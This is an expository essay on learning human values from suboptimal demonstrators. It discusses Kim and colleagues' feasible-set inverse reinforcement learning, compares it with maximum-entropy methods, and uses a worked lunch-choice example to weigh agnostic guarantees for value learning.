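Kim and colleagues do without the optimal demonstrator. The observer declares a suboptimality level εₖ for each demonstrator k, meaning the most that she could be losing by the true reward function. Let dₖ be her occupancy measure, scaled to add up to 1, and let r · d be the sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions. A reward function r remains feasible if, for every demonstrator,

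max over all policies of r · d − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ

The left side is her regret multiplied by 1 − γ. The rewards must be zero or positive and add up to 1 over all states and actions, because otherwise the observer could satisfy any declared level by making every reward tiny.

For each alternative policy this is a linear inequality in the rewards, but there are a great many policies. The condition can be written more compactly. A reward function is feasible if we can find a number v(s) for each state such that

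v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state s and action a

(1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

The first line ensures that v(s) is at least the value of the best policy from state s. The second limits how far each demonstrator can fall below that value. The constraints are linear, so standard software can search the set, and they include no formula for how people make mistakes.

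Suppose passengers choose each day between a direct train and a faster route with a change. One passenger has studied the timetable and takes the faster route on 99% of days. The observer declares a level of 0.01 for her, meaning that he assumes she loses at most 0.01 a day on average. If the direct train were better for her by g, she would lose an average of 0.99g a day, so g can be at most about 0.0101. The other passengers always take the direct train. The observer doesn't know whether they have seen the timetable, so he declares a level of 1, the most anyone could lose. At that level, their choices don't rule out any preference between the two routes.

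### When the feasible set shrinks

A new demonstrator adds constraints and removes none, so the feasible set can never grow. It shrinks whenever her declared level is less than the amount she would lose under some reward function that was feasible before she was added. Kim and colleagues also give a simple condition under which this must happen. Suppose that the earlier demonstrators have used 50 pairs of state and action between them, and that the newcomer spends 20% of her time on other pairs. A reward function that gives 1/50 to each of the 50 pairs and nothing to the rest is feasible at first, because it makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal. The newcomer loses 0.2/50 = 0.004 under it, so it is no longer feasible if her declared level is below 0.004.

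Two theorems concern how close the set comes to the one that an optimal demonstrator would have given. Both measure the gap by the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward function in the set, and both assume that the declared levels do not exclude the true reward function. If d⋆ is the occupancy measure of the optimal policy, the first theorem states that

gap ≤ min over mixtures of demonstrators of ‖d − d⋆‖₁ + ε

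where d and ε are the mixture's averages of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and declared levels. A mixture loses at most ε under any feasible reward, and the optimal policy can't do much worse than the mixture if the two visit nearly the same things. This result still needs the demonstrators to be nearly optimal, at least when averaged together.

The second theorem guarantees a gap of at most δ if the data meet a condition for every reward function under which the optimal policy would lose more than δ. In effect, for each such reward function, the data must include a demonstrator who would do worse than the optimal policy by at least εₖ − δ. Her total loss would then be more than εₖ, so that reward function is not feasible. If the condition can be met, finitely many demonstrators are enough, though the proof does not establish how many.

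Poor demonstrators are therefore useful when the observer knows almost exactly how poor they are and their behaviour would still look bad under the wrong rewards. The second condition is hard to meet. For example, a passenger who always takes the direct train provides no evidence against a reward function that favours that train, because her choices are optimal under it.

A gap of zero means that the optimal policy is best under every feasible reward function, but other policies may be equally good. A constant reward function is always feasible, as it was for Ng and Russell, and it gives a helper no guidance. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward function under which the demonstrators, on average, beat a clearly worse baseline by the widest margin. An observer who knows that one demonstrator does better than another by a certain amount can add this as a constraint, which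 also rules out constant reward functions.

If these conditions hold and the selection rule avoids such ties, a helper can find a policy that serves the demonstrators' values better than any of them does. This result depends mainly on the declared levels, which state how much people lose by their own true values. The observer must therefore already know something about those values to declare a level. The data cannot show that he has set a level too low, because a reward function under which all options are equally good fits any behaviour. In the train example, if he wrongly declares a level of 0.01 for the passengers who always go direct, the feasible set contains only reward functions under which the two routes are almost equally good. It then excludes the true reward function if changing trains is much better.

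Kim and colleagues accept that the levels may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with high values and lowering them while checking performance on separate data. This is sensible for tasks where someone can measure performance, but we have no such measure of what a person values in general.

### Why counting choices can mislead

Maximum-entropy methods can account for demonstrators' quality by assuming a lower β for those who choose less carefully. Kim and colleagues prove that this may not be enough. Suppose the observer watches the passenger who has studied the timetable and three others who always go direct. If he uses β = 1 for all four, the direct train comes out better in the maximum-entropy fit by the largest amount that the rules allow. A lower β for the three would reduce their influence, but as long as it is above zero, enough passengers like them will outweigh the one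 who knows the timetable. Adding more of them does not change the feasible set, because a declared level of 1 rules out nothing.

They prove a similar result for methods that learn from rankings of demonstrations. Their example has three options and four demonstrators. The best demonstrator always chooses the first option, two mediocre ones nearly always choose the second, and the worst always chooses the third. The data contain only three comparisons, in which each of the other demonstrators beats the worst. Two of these favour the second option, and the fitted reward goes entirely to it. Adding the missing comparisons, in which the best demonstrator beats each of the mediocre ones, would give the first option the highest reward. The example shows that these methods can learn the wrong reward from an incomplete ranking, but it is not evidence against using complete rankings.

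For both kinds of method, the error can stay large even when the first theorem's bound for the feasible set is arbitrarily small. The comparison somewhat favours the feasible set, because correct declared levels give it exactly the information it needs.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid of 20 by 20 squares with one goal and 20 portals, which carry a walker from one square to another. A demonstrator who did not know about a portal walked as if it were not there. In one set of tests, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other set each demonstrator knew a single portal, and each knew a different one. The researchers measured how much the optimal policy would lose under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

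| Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One, who knows one portal | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Twenty, who know from 1 to 20 portals | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One, who knows one portal (second set) | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Twenty, who know one portal each | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The last row is the most striking result. None of the twenty demonstrators was close to optimal, but together they knew every portal, and the feasible-set method combined what they knew. Maximum entropy hardly improved, because at each portal 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past. However, the measure is one-sided, since a reward function that treated everything as equal would score a perfect 0. The selection rule is meant to prevent this, but the scores alone do not show how well a helper would do by following the inferred rewards.

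The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and arithmetic problems that required one to five chained calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made incorrect calls to the others. The researchers measured how often the trained model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one, where chance would give 50%. The feasible-set method reached 63.7% with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3% because it had learned to give higher scores to the errors that most of the demonstrators made.

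These results are good evidence that a learner can combine people's separate areas of competence without a model of their mistakes. In both experiments, however, every part of the task had someone in the full group who got it right. Suppose instead that every passenger goes direct because none has seen the timetable. An honest observer declares a level high enough to allow for this, so the feasible set includes some reward functions that favour the direct route and some that favour the other. If the baseline is someone who picks a route at random, the selection rule chooses the reward function under which going direct beats that baseline by the widest margin. The observer therefore reaches the same conclusion as if he had assumed that the passengers were optimal.

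### Transfer from an imperfect demonstrator

Unlike work on feasible sets, which avoids any formula for people's choices, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps the maximum-entropy formula but allows for departures from it. The observer chooses from a list of environments where to watch the demonstrator next. He watches her in each one in turn until he has a rough estimate of her reward, then picks the environment where he would learn most about the parts he is still unsure of. If she follows the formula with a known level of noise and her reward is a weighted sum of known features, the loss from using the inferred reward in any environment on the list shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. In experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

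If the demonstrator departs from the assumed formula, for example because the observer is wrong about the noise, the bound gains an error term proportional to how far she is from optimal. Watching her for longer does not remove this error. The bound therefore guarantees a result close to what she values only if she nearly follows the formula.

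## 2015–2026: Whether agnostic guarantees are worth seeking for value learning

Several alignment researchers have asked for bounds that weaken gradually as people depart from the assumed model. One reason dates back at least to 2015, when Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student in machine learning, wrote the essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He argued that a machine that learns a false fact may detect the error when its predictions fail, but one that learns the wrong values may never encounter evidence of its mistake. He did not think people could simply label their values for the machine, because they are often wrong about what they value. He wanted a better theory of learning from indirect evidence, including guarantees that a learner will recover quantities nobody observes directly, under well-understood assumptions.

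In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano argued for working on a theory of human mistakes because nobody else was likely to do it. He expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people fairly well and match the performance of experts. He cared about the knowledge we need to control AI but not to build it. Such a theory fits that description, since a company can sell forecasts or skilled imitation without one. He thought it reasonable to deal with the problem when it comes up, but argued that earlier theoretical work could help identify other practical approaches to test.

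In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), Skalse turns the request into a question that a theorem could answer: is the error in the inferred reward somehow proportional to the error in the human model? If it is, he writes, IRL may be a feasible way to learn people's preferences, and if not, we should probably give up on it. He also wants to know how much data a learner needs, and how a system should act on a reward function that it knows only to be close to the right one. He thought that, with more attention, the field could have a mathematical theory of how to specify goals for AI systems in perhaps one to three years.

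Taylor et al. (2016) sought stronger guarantees, which they admitted might seem extreme, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls for an "agnostic regret bound" that holds even when the true environment is outside the learner's hypothesis class. That bound would be agnostic about how the world works, but a learner that satisfied it could still be wrong about what people want. Steinhardt and Skalse are concerned with errors about people, and both want guarantees to rest on explicit assumptions rather than on none.

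### Three candidate theorems

The results so far suggest three theorems that the designer of a value-learning system might want. Each would hold with high probability, and in each, ε is the error that more data can remove.

A prediction theorem would limit how often the learner is wrong about the demonstrator's choices:

error(learner) ≤ η + ε

An agnostic guarantee bounds a learner's error relative to η, the error of the best rule in its class. Balcan and colleagues proved one for shoppers. Such a guarantee would let a designer claim that the system predicts people's choices about as well as any rule in its class could, as long as circumstances stay similar. Anyone could test this claim on new choices.

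A performance theorem would compare the learner with the demonstrator by her true reward function:

J(learner) ≥ J(demonstrator) − ε

With an agnostic guarantee, a designer could claim that people lose almost nothing by handing a task over to the system. That claim could be true even if the people and the system both did the task badly.

A values theorem would compare the learner with the best possible policy:

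regret(learner) ≤ C · d + ε

Here d is the distance between what the demonstrator does and what the human model predicts she will do, and C is a constant. The designer could then claim that a nearly correct model of how people choose is enough to serve them nearly as well as possible. Unlike the other two theorems, this one might justify a system in overruling someone for her own good.

### An apple or a bar of chocolate

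Suppose a woman chooses between an apple and a bar of chocolate every day at lunch. By her own standards, the apple is worth 1 and the chocolate 0. She picks the chocolate on 70% of days, with no pattern an observer can see.

An observer who predicts her choices with a utility function has to name the same food every day, because a utility maximiser always picks the food it ranks higher. The best prediction is chocolate, which is wrong on 30% of days. So η is 0.3, and a learner that always predicts chocolate satisfies the prediction theorem with no excess error. But a helper who acts on this prediction and brings her chocolate every day gives her nothing she values, while she would have got 0.3 a day by choosing for herself. Her loss, measured against eating an apple every day, rises from 0.7 to 1.

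The performance theorem would rule this helper out. If he knows nothing about what the foods are worth to her, he can be sure of matching her only by bringing the apple on 30% of days, as she does. She then gets 0.3 a day, and her bad choices continue. He also predicts her choices less accurately than before, because if he picks his days at random, on 42% of days he will bring a different food from the one she would have chosen.

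We can prove a values theorem for this example if we limit the possible rewards. Suppose the foods differ in value by at most 1, and the observer assumes that the woman is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. He knows exactly how often she picks each food and brings her the one she picks more often. If he brings the wrong food, and the better one is worth g more, his regret is g. She must have picked the better food at most half the time, whereas the model predicts that she would pick it with probability σ(g), which is at least 0.5 + 0.23g for any g up to 1. Her behaviour therefore differs from the prediction by at least 0.23g. If d is that difference, then

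regret ≤ 4.4 × d

This guarantee can be useful. When the apple is worth 1 more than the chocolate, the model predicts that someone will pick it on 73% of days. If she picks it on 68%, d is 0.05 and the theorem limits the helper's regret to 0.22, less than the 0.32 she loses by choosing for herself. The woman in our example picks the apple on only 30% of days, so d is 0.43 and the limit is 1.9, which guarantees nothing because nobody can lose more than 1.

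The observer cannot tell which of these situations he is in. To calculate d, he needs the model's prediction for her true reward function, which is what he is trying to learn. He can measure only the distance between her behaviour and the closest prediction the model makes under any reward function. In our example that distance is zero, because the model fits her behaviour perfectly if chocolate is worth about 0.85 more to her than an apple. A theorem that used this distance in place of d would be false, because it would guarantee almost no regret to a helper who is about to lose 1 a day.

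Problems with more than two options can be worse. Hong and colleagues obtained a bound on the reward error that shrinks with the error in the human model, but only by assuming that the evidence about the reward is well behaved. Skalse and Abate showed that when almost any reward function is possible, a tiny error in the assumed discount rate can leave the inferred reward badly wrong, so no finite C works in that setting. Still, Skalse's choice between proportional error and giving up on IRL seems too stark, because whether the error is proportional depends on which reward functions we allow. For example, it is proportional for two foods whose values differ by at most 1.

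### Declaring how well she chooses

An observer who cannot measure the woman's mistakes needs some other source of information about them. Kim and colleagues' method lets him declare the most that each demonstrator could be losing. Let a be the apple's share of the reward and 1 − a the chocolate's share, so that the truth is a = 1. If the apple is the better food, the woman loses 1.4a − 0.7 a day on average, and if the chocolate is better, she loses 0.3 − 0.6a. The observer can then work out which values of a are compatible with what he declares:

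| What the observer declares | Possible values of a |
|---|---|
| She loses at most 0.1 | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| She loses at most 0.7 | 0 to 1 |
| She loses at most 0.7, and a second person, who picks the apple on 95% of days, loses at most 0.1 | 0.45 to 1 |
| She loses at least 0.6 and at most 0.7 | 0.93 to 1 |

The declaration in the first row excludes the truth. A helper who trusts it will think that she can lose at most 0.14 a day if he brings chocolate, but might lose 0.33 if he brings apples. He will therefore bring chocolate, and she will lose 1. Her behaviour is consistent with every value of a in his range, so he can't detect the error by observing her.

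The second declaration is true but useless, because it allows every preference between the foods. Adding the second woman helps a great deal. If the helper always brings apples, the most he can now lose is about 0.11, and in fact he loses nothing. Both women do worse than that when they choose for themselves. But this works only if the two women share values, much as Noothigattu and colleagues had to assume their teachers did. The helper also has to be right about which woman chooses well. If he swapped the women in his declarations, he would conclude that a is at most 0.57 and bring chocolate.

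The last row goes beyond Kim and colleagues' basic method because it also uses a declared minimum loss. With that addition, an observer can work out *a* almost exactly from the behaviour of a woman who usually chooses badly. An observer who knows that she loses at least 0.6 a day hardly needs to watch her, because she could lose that much only by often turning down something much better, and the food she most often turns down is the apple.

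The result here depends largely on the declarations. This is not a reason to reject the method, because the declarations let others see and dispute the crucial assumption. An observer who assumed that she was Boltzmann-rational would have reached the same wrong conclusion as in the first row, but the assumption that caused the error would have been harder to find.

### Can a theorem about values be agnostic?

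One objection is that the project is misconceived because "agnostic value learning" is a contradiction in terms. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. In our example, a helper who assumes nothing about the woman has to allow for any value of a between 0 and 1. Whichever food he brings, he might lose 1. The best he can do is toss a coin, which limits his expected loss to 0.5. A better guarantee requires an assumption that connects her choices to her values.

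This is right about a guarantee that assumes nothing, but even agnostic classification assumes that new papayas come from the same source as the old ones. A values theorem could assume that the human model is wrong by at most a stated amount, rather than exactly right. The values theorem would still be in a weaker position than classification, because a papaya learner can estimate its error by tasting more papayas, while more records of the woman's lunches will not show how far she is from the model that describes her values.

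The best rule in a class may also depend on where the person was observed, not only on the person. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates the difficulty with a straight line fitted to data that lie on a curve. If the true relationship is y = x², the best line for values of x spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1, and between 2 and 3 it has a slope of 5. More data from either range would only make us more certain of the slope for that range. Similarly, the utility function that best fits our diner may depend on which canteen the observer visited.

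Steinhardt adds that calling a quantity in a model someone's utility function does not make it one. He imagines a model of which drinks people buy that leaves out temperature. People want cold drinks on warm days, so the model has to fit this pattern in some other way. It may attribute the effect to another variable that changes with the weather, assign more uncertainty to everyone's tastes, or move the drinks' utilities closer together so that random noise can explain the switching. In any of these cases, it could still forecast sales well.

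*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that people may have no fixed rate for trading off health against pleasure. If our diner has none, there may be no true a, in which case her regret is undefined. A values theorem does not apply where her values are unsettled, but most people have firm views about many of the things a helper might do for them.

Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred utility function by how well it predicts choices in a wide variety of situations, including ones that have not come up. An observer could watch what our diner orders a week in advance, or what she takes when the chocolate is out of sight. If she usually picks the apple in those situations, the observer learns that his model of her as having a fixed preference for chocolate is wrong. He still does not learn which of her choices reflects her values, since she may be tempted at the counter or too strict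 with herself a week ahead. Steinhardt also concedes that it is unclear how to train a system to predict well in situations that nobody observes.

### Loose bounds and rare disasters

A true theorem can be too weak to use. For example, the limit of 1.9 is uninformative for a loss that can never exceed 1. Bounds tend to be weaker for longer tasks because small errors accumulate over many steps. Worst-case bounds must also cover people unlike anyone who exists. A designer might reasonably prefer a system that has worked well in a thousand trials to one with a theorem that does not rule out complete failure.

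Trials test only what someone can measure. A thousand lunches would show that the helper predicts the woman's choices and that she eats what he brings, but not that she would have been better off with apples. Testing is probably the better guide where we can measure success directly, such as whether a robot reaches a shop. The argument for theory is stronger where nobody can check the result, but the theorem's assumptions are also hardest to check in those cases.

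Averages can also hide disasters. A helper whose regret averages 0.001 a day might be almost perfect every day, or might lose 1 on one day in a thousand. With lunches the difference hardly matters, unless the one bad lunch contains something she is severely allergic to. UK AISI points out that training a system on the situations it currently meets gives only an average-case bound, so single errors can still occur. It calls for a bound that holds even when some mistakes lead to irreversible "trap" states. The learner's total regret should grow more slowly than the number of choices it makes, so that its average loss per choice falls towards zero.

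The same agenda suggests a more modest aim for cases in which a learner cannot identify the true reward function R*. It could look for a lower and an upper limit:

R_low ≤ R* ≤ R_high

These bounds need only be tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. In the third row of the table, the apple is worth between 0.45 and 1 and the chocolate between 0 and 0.55. A cautious helper who compares the lower limits will bring the apple. If the canteen introduces a cake that might contain nuts, he will not bring it until he has learned more, because the lower limit on its value is terrible. Finding such bounds seems a more realistic goal than finding the exact reward. However, a helper who always chose by the lower limit would never bring her anything new, even if she would have liked it.

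The helper could also decline to choose. UK AISI asks whether a system could abstain on questions where it might do harm and still guarantee limited regret. In the lunch example, the helper might ask the woman whenever his possible loss exceeds 0.2. He would not need to ask in the third row, where the loss from bringing apples is at most about 0.11. He would have to ask in the second row, because either food could result in a loss of 1. Even a loose bound is useful here, because the helper can use it to decide when he knows too little to act alone.

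### Asking her, or asking a language model

If the helper is going to ask questions anyway, he might do better to start with them. The woman may say at once that she wishes she ate more apples. Systems that converse with people can easily ask such questions, and the helper seems to learn more from her answer than from watching months of her lunches.

But the helper still has to decide how far to trust her. Suppose she says "apple", and he assumes that the food she names is at most 0.1 worse for her than the other. Then a is at least 0.45, almost exactly what he learned from the second woman. Her answer serves the same purpose as the choice of a demonstrator who chooses well, and it requires the same kind of declared assumption. That assumption may be easier to defend, because she is not looking at the chocolate when she answers, but it may also be wrong, if she says "apple" because she thinks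 she ought to. Asking therefore provides evidence that a values theorem could apply to, but it doesn't replace the theorem.

Large language models are another source of knowledge about how people's choices differ from their preferences. They learn from a great deal of text about temptation, habit and regret, and can often explain why someone who keeps choosing chocolate might prefer to choose differently. Steinhardt and Evans doubted that anyone could easily write down what we know about addiction as formal assumptions, but a model that has learned it from text may make this unnecessary.

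A reader commenting on Steinhardt's essay makes the related argument that value learning is a research project in anthropology, which only a system able to do scientific work could carry out. Given data that obviously lie on a curve, such a system would stop fitting a straight line and try other models until it found one that seemed to fit.

This is a good reply to the example of the curve, where the data show that the line is wrong. It is less convincing about values, because the data may never show that a model of them is wrong. The Boltzmann model with a preference for chocolate already fits our diner perfectly, so a better scientist would have no misfit to explain. The scientist would need other evidence, such as how the diner talks about her lunches, and a view about how that evidence bears on her values. A language model may well supply a sensible view, but whether it is right for this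 woman depends on her values, which nobody observes directly. The model has learned how people write about their choices, and that writing is also human behaviour.

One project Christiano lists in *AI alignment topics* would give such claims a firmer basis. He asks whether we could produce a varied collection of agents whose values we know, such that inferring a human's values is just another problem of the same kind. If we could, inferring values would be like judging papayas, because a learner could see each agent's behaviour, guess its values and find out whether it was right. An agnostic guarantee of η + ε would then limit its errors about values instead of choices.

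The difficulty is making humans typical of the agents in the collection. Researchers can program the values of simulated agents, but those agents err only in ways the researchers thought of. Even if the collection included realistic people, the guarantee would hold only on average across all the agents. A learner that is right about 98% of agents could be wrong about every human if humans made up less than 2% of the collection.

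### Using a bound to decide what to find out

The last argument for gradual bounds does not require anyone to trust the final number. A bound also shows which of its inputs matter most, and so where more information would help. Suppose the second woman picks the apple with probability p and loses at most ℓ a day. If the apple were worse than the chocolate by g, she would lose pg a day on average, so g can be at most ℓ/p. A helper who always brings apples therefore has

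regret ≤ ℓ/p

With p = 0.95 and ℓ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105. If the observer watched her for years and found that she had begun to pick the apple every day, it would improve only to 0.1. If he instead learned enough about her to be sure that she loses at most 0.05, it would fall to about 0.053. He should therefore spend his time finding out how well she chooses, perhaps by checking what she knows about the food or asking whether she regrets her lunches, rather than recording more of them. He can also use the bound to see how much a small error in ℓ matters. If she really loses up to 0.12, his regret is at most 0.126. A theorem that holds only when she is optimal would not help him decide what to investigate or work out the effect of a small error.

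The form of the records can matter as much as their number. Steinhardt and Evans distinguish data that follow the same people over time from the much more common data that capture different people at each moment. They give the example of a politician whose support in the polls rises by 2 points after a speech. The rise could mean that 2% of voters switched to her, or that 6% did and 4% went the other way.

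A canteen that records only its total sales has the same problem. If 70% of sales are chocolate, every customer may be like our diner, or 70% of customers may take chocolate every day because they love it while the rest always take apples. A learner forecasting the next anonymous sale has an η of 0.3 in both cases. A helper who followed each customer for a few weeks could tell the cases apart. In the second case, he could bring everyone the food they always choose and have a good chance of serving them well. In the first, he would see that each customer's choices vary and that he needs to find out why.

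Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to a person's values and concentrating on getting those right. In their example of a person who spends 99 days on a boring task, the important prediction might be whether she would accept a short cut. For our diner, it might be what she chooses for lunch when she is offered the choice well in advance. If the observer picked the right days, a prediction theorem that gave more weight to errors on those days would be a better guide to her values than one that counted every lunch equally.
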